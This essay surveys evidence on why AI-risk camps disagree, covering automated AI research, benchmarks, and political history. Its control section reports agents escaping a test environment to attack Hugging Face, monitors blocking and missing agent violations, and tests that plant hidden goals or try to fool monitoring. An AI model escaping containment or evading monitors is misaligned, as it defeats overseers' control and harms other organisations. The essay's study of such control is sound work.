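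Much of that agreement is conditional. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept what superhuman AI would mean without thinking it any more likely, and Kokotajlo could accept that today's AI is a normal technology without changing his timeline. The statement is better evidence of agreement on policy, since both groups wanted governments to watch for the event even though only one of them expected it.

Patel brought Kokotajlo and Erdil together in November 2026 for what he thought would be a debate, but "they ended up agreeing on a lot more than I expected". By Patel's summary, Kokotajlo saw a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, which is the top of the range he gave in the conversation itself.

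Both thought the gap between their probabilities wasn't huge, and that either figure was high enough for the world to need a serious plan. They also agreed that America should stop antagonising China if superintelligence will require a global treaty. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause, and they differed about how kindly AIs would treat us once they greatly outnumbered and outthought us, and how reassuring it is that today's AIs mostly seem nice.

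The conversation also cleared up a misunderstanding that could have made the two men seem further apart than they are. When Patel said in his introduction that Kokotajlo thought AI was likely to kill everyone within a few years, Kokotajlo replied that he didn't expect everyone to be dead that soon. He thought people would probably lose control in a couple of years unless AI companies slowed down substantially.

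None of this shows that debate brought their views closer. Erdil's timelines had already been getting shorter for three years, so much of his move towards Kokotajlo's view probably came before they talked. Patel had also chosen a guest who already took fast change seriously. A conversation between Kokotajlo and Marcus might have gone very differently.

### An audience that came to hear about extinction

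People who know little about the subject do seem to change their minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for about 13 minutes, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin for 35 minutes and audience questions for another 13. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares compare the answers of 89 people who filled in the same survey before and after the event.

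The median estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment if companies develop AI largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change, because people chose from seven ranges, and 50% and 70% are the midpoints of neighboring ranges. The mean rose by only six percentage points, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times.

| How much people said they already knew | Number | Gave a higher risk | Gave a lower risk | Average change |
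|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This pattern would make sense if missing information mattered for newcomers but not for people who had already heard the arguments. The last row covers only ten self-described experts, two of whom changed their views, which is too few to show that experts become less worried.

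The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the comparison includes only half of the about 180 people there. That half were already far more worried than most AI researchers before Soares spoke. Some may have felt they ought to agree with him after an hour together, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote both the book and the study.

The main limitation was that no comparison group heard a different speaker. Newcomers who gave a higher risk after hearing Soares might have given a lower one after an hour with LeCun. To separate learning from persuasion, researchers could randomly assign newcomers to hear one side first, let each group hear the other side later, and question everyone again after a few months. If the two groups still differed then, the newcomers' new opinions would depend a good deal on which side they had heard first.

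## The questions on which they part and the evidence on each

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute's volunteers guessed how future evidence about AI would change their minds. Some of that evidence has since arrived, and it bears on three questions that divide the camps: whether AI research done by AI speeds itself up, whether systems that score well on tests also do useful work, and whether capable systems stay within their instructions. On the first question, events in 2026 favoured people who expect fast change. The evidence on the second is more mixed. On the third, both sides accept what happened but disagree about what it means.

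### Does AI research done by AI feed on itself?

Kokotajlo expects AI to take over research inside an AI company and then improve itself faster and faster. Erdil thinks a shortage of chips and data will probably prevent that for years. Both expect AI to help researchers, so evidence that it helps doesn't favour either of them.

Severin Field, who ran the 2025 survey of 111 experts, found the same dividing line in interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025 (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*). Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself in this way. But 16 doubted at some point that the result would be explosive growth. In *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), Field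 writes that people accept the "self-improvement" part of "recursive self-improvement" but argue about the "recursive" part.

Researchers at the leading AI companies mostly saw a clear path from coding assistants to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Company staff said their leaders encouraged them to discuss the subject, but a PhD student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

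Interviewees offered three explanations for this divide: people who believe in the technology go to work for the companies, companies have investors to impress, and company staff have watched earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. The first two would make company staff overconfident, and the third would make them better informed. The interviews can't show which matters most. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and ten of those came through recommendations or personal contacts, so the 20 out of 25 is a poor guide to the field.

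Fifteen interviewees distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI. Figures in OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, fit that expectation. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Staff said the main ideas behind the company's newest models still came mostly from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT. The percentages are OpenAI's own estimates, and its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the agents improved.

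Anthropic rates its own research work on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that 26% of the work had reached AL4 by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and that none had reached AL5. This share can rise without research getting faster, for example if people spend the time they save on checking what the AI did. As of September, Anthropic hadn't found a sustained doubling of its research pace.

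In November METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into a single number (The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty.

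If the pace doubled and 80% of the increase came from AI, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one, so AI sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. That matches the factor that led Kokotajlo's group to expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

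The case for acceleration depends on models that outsiders can't examine. Zvi accepts that the data from Anthropic's public models alone could be explained by a single jump at the release of Mythos, with no change in the underlying trend. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's own caveats that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. OpenAI's results are another reason for caution, because its best models gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the index from August 2025, only 17% faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024.

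Estimates of how much AI helps vary even more when companies ask their staff.

| Estimate | Date | What it measures | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August 2025 onwards | Gains on the capabilities index, compared with Epoch's trend | 1.17 times |
| Redwood Research | April 2026 | How much faster staff would have to work to match AI's help | 1.55 times |
| METR | October 2026 | Gains on Anthropic's index, compared with its earlier trend | 1.9 times |
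| Anthropic staff survey | April 2026 | Their own productivity | 4 times |
| Anthropic staff, informal polls | October 2026 | Their own productivity | 12 times |

The second row comes from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a reply to the survey in the fourth row. A 2025 METR trial gives good reason to distrust what people say about their own speed. In it, 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI and others without it. They took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them 20% faster, as IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* recounts. The models in that trial are long out of date, but the programmers' misjudgement still matters. METR (2026) said in May that an earlier staff survey at Anthropic provided little evidence about overall risk, and in November it called the informal polls very weak evidence.

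The last row could still be accurate without contradicting METR's. If AI makes a share p of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s]

If AI does 55% of the work 12 times faster, the work as a whole gets done 2.0 times faster. Even infinitely fast AI would raise that figure only to 2.2, because the other 45% would still take as long as before. The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic.

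A company can also double its pace without starting an intelligence explosion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which progress keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the supply of chips stop growing. In their model that happens if

r × u × c > 1

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort. The term u is the proportional rise in research productivity when AI gains one point on the capabilities index, and c is the number of points AI gains when its algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient.

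Cunningham and colleagues estimate r at 1 and c at 6.5, so u has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%, to sustain an acceleration. To estimate u, they take the fourfold gain in Anthropic's staff survey, which they consider too high, and spread it over the 16 points that Claude gained between early 2025 and mid-2026. This gives 9% per point. They conclude that the feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, although the loops seem to be getting stronger.

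The 15% threshold is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite an estimate of ten times. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, so 9% would be enough. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assumed, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is most useful for showing which numbers companies need to publish.

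Better data could change both Erdil's and Kokotajlo's views. If a company's progress kept accelerating without more chips, Erdil would lose his main objection to a fast intelligence explosion. If progress stayed at twice the old pace for another year or two while AI did more of the research, Kokotajlo's scenario would look less likely. METR saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in that finding and had changed its mind several times during the investigation. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and computing power to their teams, to see how far one can replace the other. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking managers what they could achieve with twice as much of each.

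### Do high test scores turn into useful work?

Marcus, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's test scores to rise much faster than its usefulness. People with short timelines think the scores reflect real ability and that useful work will follow. Both sides agree that scores have risen. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes the annual AI Index, reports that tests meant to stay difficult for years now become too easy for AI within months. Once every good model gets nearly full marks on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell whether models are improving.

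METR designed its time horizon to avoid this problem, since tasks can in principle be any length. Field's interviewees repeatedly cited it when he asked what would signal that AI was close to improving itself. But in June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, near the upper end of what METR can measure. Field notes that it is hard to assemble enough tasks that take people several days.

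The best-known version of the time horizon also requires AI to succeed only half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A simple curve that passes through both points is

P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)^0.585]

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and P(t) is the chance that the AI succeeds. For a model with a horizon of almost five hours, the curve gives a 72% chance of success on a one-hour task, 43% on an eight-hour task and 22% on a forty-hour task. So the model would still fail more than a quarter of one-hour tasks, which is the unreliability Marcus complains about. A 22% chance of finishing a week's work may still be valuable if somebody can check the work quickly, but it is nearly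 useless if checking takes another week.

Anthropic found the same pattern in actual use, reporting in its Economic Index that Claude succeeds less often as tasks get longer. That is some evidence that the tests measure something real, but users probably bring Claude the tasks they expect it to manage. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn that test scores may not reflect how much research AI automates. They also suggest tracking how companies divide their research spending, because a company that trusts AI to do research should spend relatively more on computing and less on people.

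The wider economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three. Much of the period they looked back on came before coding agents worked well, so the survey doesn't show what current AI could do for firms.

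Use of coding agents is uneven even among people who write code for work or research. The share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub showing signs of these agents more than doubled between late 2025 and Anthropic's 2026 study of its own coding tool. But Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) found that only 20% of 1,260 social scientists had adopted coding agents as of February and March, although 81% had tried chatbots in their research.

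Revenue growth is evidence for shorter timelines. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. Early in 2026 it was growing at a rate of eight times a year. Erdil's case for long timelines rested on growth slowing as the industry got bigger, but growth has sped up.

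That doesn't refute him yet, because the total's growth rate can rise even if no company's does. Todd puts OpenAI's growth at three to four times a year and Anthropic's at ten. The total's growth would accelerate, for example, if one company started at $10 billion and tripled every year while another started at $1 billion and grew tenfold every year.

| Year | First company | Second company | Total | Growth in total |
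|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $10bn | $1bn | $11bn | |
| 1 | $30bn | $10bn | $40bn | 3.6 times |
| 2 | $90bn | $100bn | $190bn | 4.8 times |
| 3 | $270bn | $1,000bn | $1,270bn | 6.7 times |

Neither company's growth has sped up. The pattern ends once the second company makes up most of the total. Erdil's slowdown would then show if that company couldn't keep growing tenfold.

Slow adoption by ordinary firms would do little to change Kokotajlo's mind, since his scenario only requires AI to be good at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI will advance quickly in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as software and mathematics, and lag elsewhere. In that case, Kokotajlo could be right about what happens inside AI companies, and Narayanan and Kapoor could be right for some time about everyone else. If firms' productivity rose by 10% in the next three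 years, rather than the 1.4% that executives expect, Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of decades would start to look too slow.

### Can people keep capable systems within their instructions?

The main evidence on this question is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment. Field wrote in August that the model had "outsmarted its own engineers", while LeCun blamed the engineers for building a leaky environment.

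Both descriptions may be correct. A leaky environment explains how the agents got out but not why they tried. People who share Gebru's view don't need a theory of machine goals, because they can say that one company's faulty product harmed another company and that courts already know how to handle such cases.

The attack came closer than anything before it to the evidence that sceptics in the institute's 2023 project said would shift their views. But it didn't fully demonstrate an AI copying itself, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown without help, which the project's most useful crux required.

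A single incident also doesn't show how often agents break their rules, but Anthropic has published some figures that help. In August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its main internal platform, and an automatic monitor checked each action beforehand. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions.

A sceptic can point out that the agents stayed within bounds 99.998% of the time, and a worried reader can reply that the remainder came to more than 21,000 blocked actions in a month at one company. Neither figure reliably shows how often the agents broke the rules, because some of the blocked actions may have been harmless and the monitor can't count the violations it missed. If every block was justified and the monitor caught 90% of violations, it missed about 2,400. If it caught half, it missed more than 21,000.

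A second system looks for problems after the event. It flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. People therefore rely on AI to decide what needs their attention, which is reasonable only if that AI is reliable. One way to check is to plant violations and count how many get through. METR lists a March 2026 exercise in which it tried to defeat Anthropic's monitoring. Such tests need repeating, because an agent that can't fool the monitor now may be able to months later.

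Companies have responded to the danger roughly as LeCun would predict. OpenAI's documented work on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September 2026, growing faster after the Hugging Face attack. If serious incidents become rarer over the next few years while agents become more capable, that will support his comparison with jet engines, which engineers made safe by fixing one fault after another. If incidents continue despite this work, or are discovered only long after they happen, Kokotajlo's fears will seem more justified.

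Fewer incidents might not reassure Kokotajlo much, since he worries about AI that behaves well until it no longer has to. He would need a method that reliably detects goals an AI is trying to hide. Researchers could test such a method by training a hidden goal into a model and asking a separate team to find it. Repeated success with increasingly capable models would be good evidence against his view, although a goal researchers planted may be easier to find than one nobody intended.

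### Whose forecasts have been right?

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants who were more concerned about AI forecast neither better nor worse overall than those who were less concerned. Their accuracy there therefore gives little reason to trust one side over the other when the evidence is ambiguous.

Both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters, who were less worried, underestimated it more. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median AI expert on its newer panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

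Another forecast may also prove too low. According to Cunningham and colleagues, METR reported in August 2025 how likely experts and superforecasters thought it was that growth in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR's finding of a near doubling in Anthropic's pace by October 2026 makes 8% look low, but it doesn't settle the question because it uses a different measure and covers only one company.

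People worried about AI risk have also underestimated progress. Zvi points out that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

*AI 2027* has been wrong in both directions. By its team's own grading, progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, and by that November the team had moved its AGI forecasts later. A year afterwards, Zvi thought events were several months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who followed the team's revisions in late 2025 would therefore have moved towards later dates just as Anthropic's progress was speeding up. These mistakes are easy to find because the team publishes and grades its forecasts, whereas aதforecast that says only that AGI is "far off" can't be checked in the same way.

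Even an excellent record of forecasting AI progress wouldn't settle how dangerous AI is, because benchmark forecasts mostly bear on whether very capable AI will arrive. Both groups in the institute's 2023 project already thought it probably would this century, but they disagreed about what would happen next.

An earlier arrival would increase the danger by leaving less time to learn how to control AI. But forecasters would still need to judge how much it would increase the danger, and a record of predicting test scores doesn't show that they can.

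A run of correct forecasts may also be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a worried forecaster gave a 25% chance that AI would reach some score by a certain date, a sceptic gave 10%, and AI reached it. Someone who had trusted the two equally should now think it 71% likely that the worried forecaster understands AI progress better. Ten independent successes like that would be overwhelming evidence. But one new training method can raise the scores on ten tests at once, and the ten successes are then only slightly stronger evidence than one.

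Forecasts of how AI systems will behave would be more relevant to the danger. Forecasters could predict how many serious breaches will occur next year, how long companies will take to notice them, and whether faults will return after companies say they have fixed them. Consistently accurate predictions would not prove anything about superintelligence, but they would give a forecaster a track record on the part of the question where the camps disagree most.

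## What widened the divisions and what narrowed them

People have changed their views on AI partly because AI has changed, but newspaper coverage, funding, open letters and election money have also widened or narrowed the divisions since 2014. It is hard to say how much, because we can't observe, for example, how 2023 would have gone without the pause letter. The best evidence is usually a person's own account of why they changed their mind, or a public reply to a particular event or publication. For some popular explanations, the only evidence is that the timing fits.

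### Frightening headlines and a mild letter

In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". By October he was comparing AI development to "summoning the demon", and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that it "could spell the end of the human race". Newspapers often illustrated such stories with the robot from the *Terminator* films. Bostrom's argument does not depend on robots or malice, so people who learned of it from these stories got a version that was easy to dismiss.

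AI researchers soon complained. Oren Etzioni thought one-sided coverage "impugned" the field. Rodney Brooks wrote that AI was a tool and not a threat, and Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The coverage drew researchers into a public argument, but their replies are weaker evidence that it changed anyone's opinion, since Brooks and Ng would probably have doubted superintelligence anyway.

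Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, looked for wording that both sides could accept. He circulated a four-paragraph letter around the institute's first conference, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, and Etzioni signed it along with Musk, Hawking, Stuart Russell and the founders of DeepMind. The signatories said that AI could do enormous good and called for research on avoiding its pitfalls. An attached list of research topics included self-driving cars and autonomous weapons as well as loss of control. People who disagreed about how likely superintelligence was could still agree that these topics were worth studying.

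The institute then gave about $7 million, most of it from Musk, to 37 research projects. The letter and the money made AI safety work more respectable for academics, but the argument about AI's dangers continued, and Etzioni published his poll of AI fellows the following year.

### Separate money and separate careers

Over the next few years, safety and ethics became separate careers with different funders. Open Philanthropy, whose money came mostly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, became the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, and in 2016 it gave about $5.5 million to start Russell's research centre at Berkeley. Ethics researchers relied more on universities, company teams and older foundations. Timnit Gebru founded her own institute in 2021 with $3.7 million from donors including the Ford and MacArthur foundations.

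The two groups also published in different places. In 2018, ethics researchers held the first conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, and safety researchers opened the Alignment Forum, a website where they could discuss work without waiting for peer review. A student in one field might therefore meet few people from the other.

Funding is a plausible reason why safety and ethics researchers seldom write papers together, but the evidence that it caused the separation is mostly timing. Funders may also have backed different people because those people already disagreed. A foundation could test this by choosing at random among applications from mixed teams, then checking whether the researchers it funded were more likely than the rejected applicants to keep working with the other field after the grants ended.

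The evidence that funding caused distrust is better, because critics said it did. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, had given money to AI safety projects and invested about $500 million in Anthropic. Later that month, Gebru argued in *Wired* that effective altruists were using their wealth to promote a dangerous kind of "AI safety".

### Three proposals for working together

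Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that it was a mistake to divide the field into near-term and long-term concerns. They argued that the rules and habits people adopt for today's AI will shape how they handle more powerful systems, and that some technical problems, such as explaining a system's decisions, matter for both.

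Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They thought that "near-term" and "long-term" each combined four separate choices.

| Choice | What people call "near-term" | What people call "long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| Abilities | AI that exists now | Much more advanced AI |
| Effects | Soon | Far in the future |
| Certainty | Well understood | Speculative |
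| Severity | Harm of any size | Extreme harm |

Research on existing AI can also address effects that may be distant, uncertain and very large, such as whether recommendation algorithms could gradually weaken democracy. If researchers said whether they disagreed about which AI to study or which effects to focus on, some disputes might turn out to be about how to divide the work.

Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas offered a more practical proposal in *Bridging the gap* (2021). They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who observed that judges can agree on a verdict while disagreeing about the theory behind it. One campaigner might want companies to report AI accidents because accidents hurt people now, and another because small accidents could warn of a loss of control. Both can support the same law without agreeing on the reason.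 The agreement may not last, though, if one side later wants something the law doesn't provide.

There is little sign that these proposals changed how most researchers behaved. Several of the six people who made them already worked at Cambridge centres that studied both kinds of concern, and most papers published since still hardly engage with the other field. But Stix and Maas's idea describes some of the alliances that formed later, even if their paper didn't cause them.

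### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, asking every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. People with quite different timelines signed it, including Musk, Russell, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Gary Marcus, who thought human-level AI was much further away than the others did.

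The letter also provoked the best-known clash between safety and ethics researchers. Its first footnote cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI was risky. Gebru, Emily Bender and two of their co-authors replied within days. They supported some of the letter's recommendations, such as labelling AI-generated media, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed them. They wanted governments to make companies disclose what data they trained on, and to deal with the exploitation of workers and the concentration of power.

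The letter clearly set off this dispute, since Gebru and her co-authors were answering it directly. It probably didn't create their disagreement, because they had been making similar complaints for years. But the footnote had used their work to support the letter, which they disliked, so they had good reason to object publicly.

Eliezer Yudkowsky also refused to sign, because he thought six months was far too little. No leading company paused. Musk had set up a new AI company, xAI, in the same month, so it was easy to suspect that he wanted time to catch up.

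### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about AI's dangers. He had thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but now put it at 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

Hinton's main reason was that digital systems can share knowledge much better than people can. People have to explain what they learn in words, and he estimates that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. Thousands of copies of one neural network can each study different data and then average the changes to their connections, so each copy benefits from what all the others learned. With a trillion connections, sharing even one bit for each would transfer ten billion times as much information as a sentence.

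Hinton was also impressed that chatbots with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a human brain knew far more facts than any person. He had spent decades trying to understand how the brain learns, and he began to suspect that the method used to train neural networks was better than the brain's.

These are good reasons to expect AI to overtake people sooner. They don't show that it will try to take control, and Hinton's argument for that claim is much the same as Bostrom's.

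Bengio said that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had shortened his estimate of the time to human-level AI from decades or centuries to between a few years and a few decades. He had known the arguments about AI's dangers for years but hadn't taken them to heart. In an August 2023 essay, he described how hard it was to accept that his life's work might be harmful, and how much he worried about his children and grandchild. His account is unusually frank, and it is evidence that an expert's feelings can affect which arguments he takes seriously. Fear for a grandchild could also make a weak argument seem stronger.

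Hinton and Bengio had helped to invent modern AI, so critics could no longer say that the warnings came only from outsiders. But their change of mind also divided them publicly from Yann LeCun, with whom they had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. There is no sign that most AI researchers followed them at once. In the AI Impacts surveys, the average probability that researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell between 2022 and 2023.

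### Texts that left room to disagree

The researcher David Krueger thought that more people would sign a single sentence than a long letter. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, took up his idea and published the Statement on AI Risk on 30 May 2023. It calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 100 professors of AI signed it, as did Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

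People could sign the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk without agreeing on how AI might kill everyone, how likely that was, when it might happen or what to do about it. Sam Altman could therefore sign alongside people who wanted his company to stop. The statement made it easier to admit to worrying about extinction, which was one of its aims, but it couldn't show how many researchers had declined to sign.

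Gebru objected to hearing about the danger from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, said that bias and misinformation were urgent too, and that societies can manage several risks at once. He didn't address her objection to who was giving the warning.

At a summit in Britain in November 2023, governments agreed to commission the *International AI Safety Report*, with Bengio as its chair. About 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, in January 2025, including people who doubted his view of the danger. The report described the evidence and the range of expert opinion but recommended no policies, so a sceptic could contribute without endorsing a pause.

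According to Business Today, the 2026 edition concluded that AI systems had moved closer to the abilities needed for a loss of control but still lacked them. A shared description like that narrows disagreement about the present but may do little to narrow it about the future, since two people can agree that AI isn't dangerous yet and still expect very different things from the next model.

### "Doomers", "accelerationists" and a bill in California

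As the argument spread in 2023, people increasingly called each other "doomers" and "accelerationists". In a manifesto that October, Marc Andreessen listed both "existential risk" and "tech ethics" as enemies of progress, although safety and ethics researchers were arguing with each other at the time.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, many commentators described it as a fight between the same two sides. The board said only that he hadn't been consistently candid, and one of its members, Helen Toner, later accused him of withholding information. The labels thus made people more likely to treat a dispute about honesty as one about extinction.

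It is hard to show that labels made the hostility worse, because people who already dislike each other tend to invent rude names. Labels are also a poor guide to people's views. Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that "doomerism" had peaked in 2023 and 2024 and was often expressed in language "reminiscent of religion or science fiction" (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September he was complaining that people accused his company, Anthropic, of it.

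In 2024 people took sides over something more concrete, a California bill called SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener proposed requiring developers to write safety plans for models that cost over $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. The state could have sued a company whose model contributed to mass deaths or at least $500 million of damage. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and Musk supported the bill. LeCun, Ng and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it, as did OpenAI, Meta and Google.

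Bengio and LeCun already disagreed before the bill, but it made the argument more personal because each side could now accuse the other of having a financial motive. Supporters pointed out that Andreessen's firm had invested in Li's company. Opponents noted that Hendrycks, whose organisation had helped sponsor the bill, had co-founded a company that tested AI for safety. Hendrycks gave up his stake in that company.

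The split over SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill, crossed party lines. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it. He objected that it regulated models by size, even though a small model might be dangerous and a large one might be used only for harmless tasks.

The fight also led to a compromise. Newsom asked Li and others to advise him on new rules, and their June 2025 report influenced Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Anthropic supported it, and Newsom signed it that September. Li had opposed SB 1047 but helped shape its successor, which is better evidence of people moving closer than another joint letter would be.

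### Did GPT-5 prove anybody right?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after Altman had raised high expectations. Marcus compared the model with what OpenAI had promised and called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Two of President Trump's advisers treated the disappointment as proof that the doomers were wrong. But METR found that GPT-5 could complete tasks that take people about 2 hours 17 minutes half the time, which was roughly what the trend from earlier models predicted.

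The GPT-5 episode seems to have worsened the tone of the debate even as forecasts moved closer together. During 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved their forecast dates later, closer to their critics', though mostly for reasons other than GPT-5. But the sceptics' celebrations made it harder for either side to admit that the other had a point.

Something similar could happen soon. In *AI #194*, from November 2026, Zvi warns that some people are already preparing to call forecasters "discredited" if nothing dramatic happens in 2027. He thinks forecasters should then lose some credibility, but not all of it. For example, one forecaster might give an intelligence explosion in 2027 a 50% chance and another might give it 5%. Somebody who trusted them equally beforehand should raise the probability that the first forecaster had the better model to about 91% if it happens, and lower it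 to about 34% if it doesn't.

### Company money and the parties

The politics of AI became more partisan after Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked President Biden's executive order on AI within hours, and Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris the next month that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. But Republicans didn't all agree, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Child-safety groups, state officials and people worried about extinction had campaigned against the ban, and their shared opposition was close to the kind of agreement that Stix and Maas had recommended.

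In August 2025, investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political group that wants light federal regulation. Amodei and other supporters of stricter rules funded a rival network, Public First. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives these results for the November 2026 elections:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | Stricter regulation | Light regulation |
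| Spent | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The second group's higher success rate is weak evidence of voters' views on AI, because many of its candidates had safe seats. Both groups supported candidates from both parties, and their most expensive race was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent $8 million to help defeat Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law, while Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

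The Bores race also divided OpenAI internally. Its president, Greg Brockman, had already given Leading the Future $25 million, and he cancelled a second donation of the same size after employees protested. Leading the Future's money didn't always buy agreement. The group spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, the winning Republican candidate for governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

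Individual donors were more partisan. In *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report that Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $116 million, mainly to Republicans, while many Democrats won by campaigning against technology companies. These donations may help explain why Democratic voters have become more worried about AI than Republicans, but so far only the timing supports that.

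### The calls for a slower pace

On 28 July 2026, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated AI research might advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow it down. The 1,171 published signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

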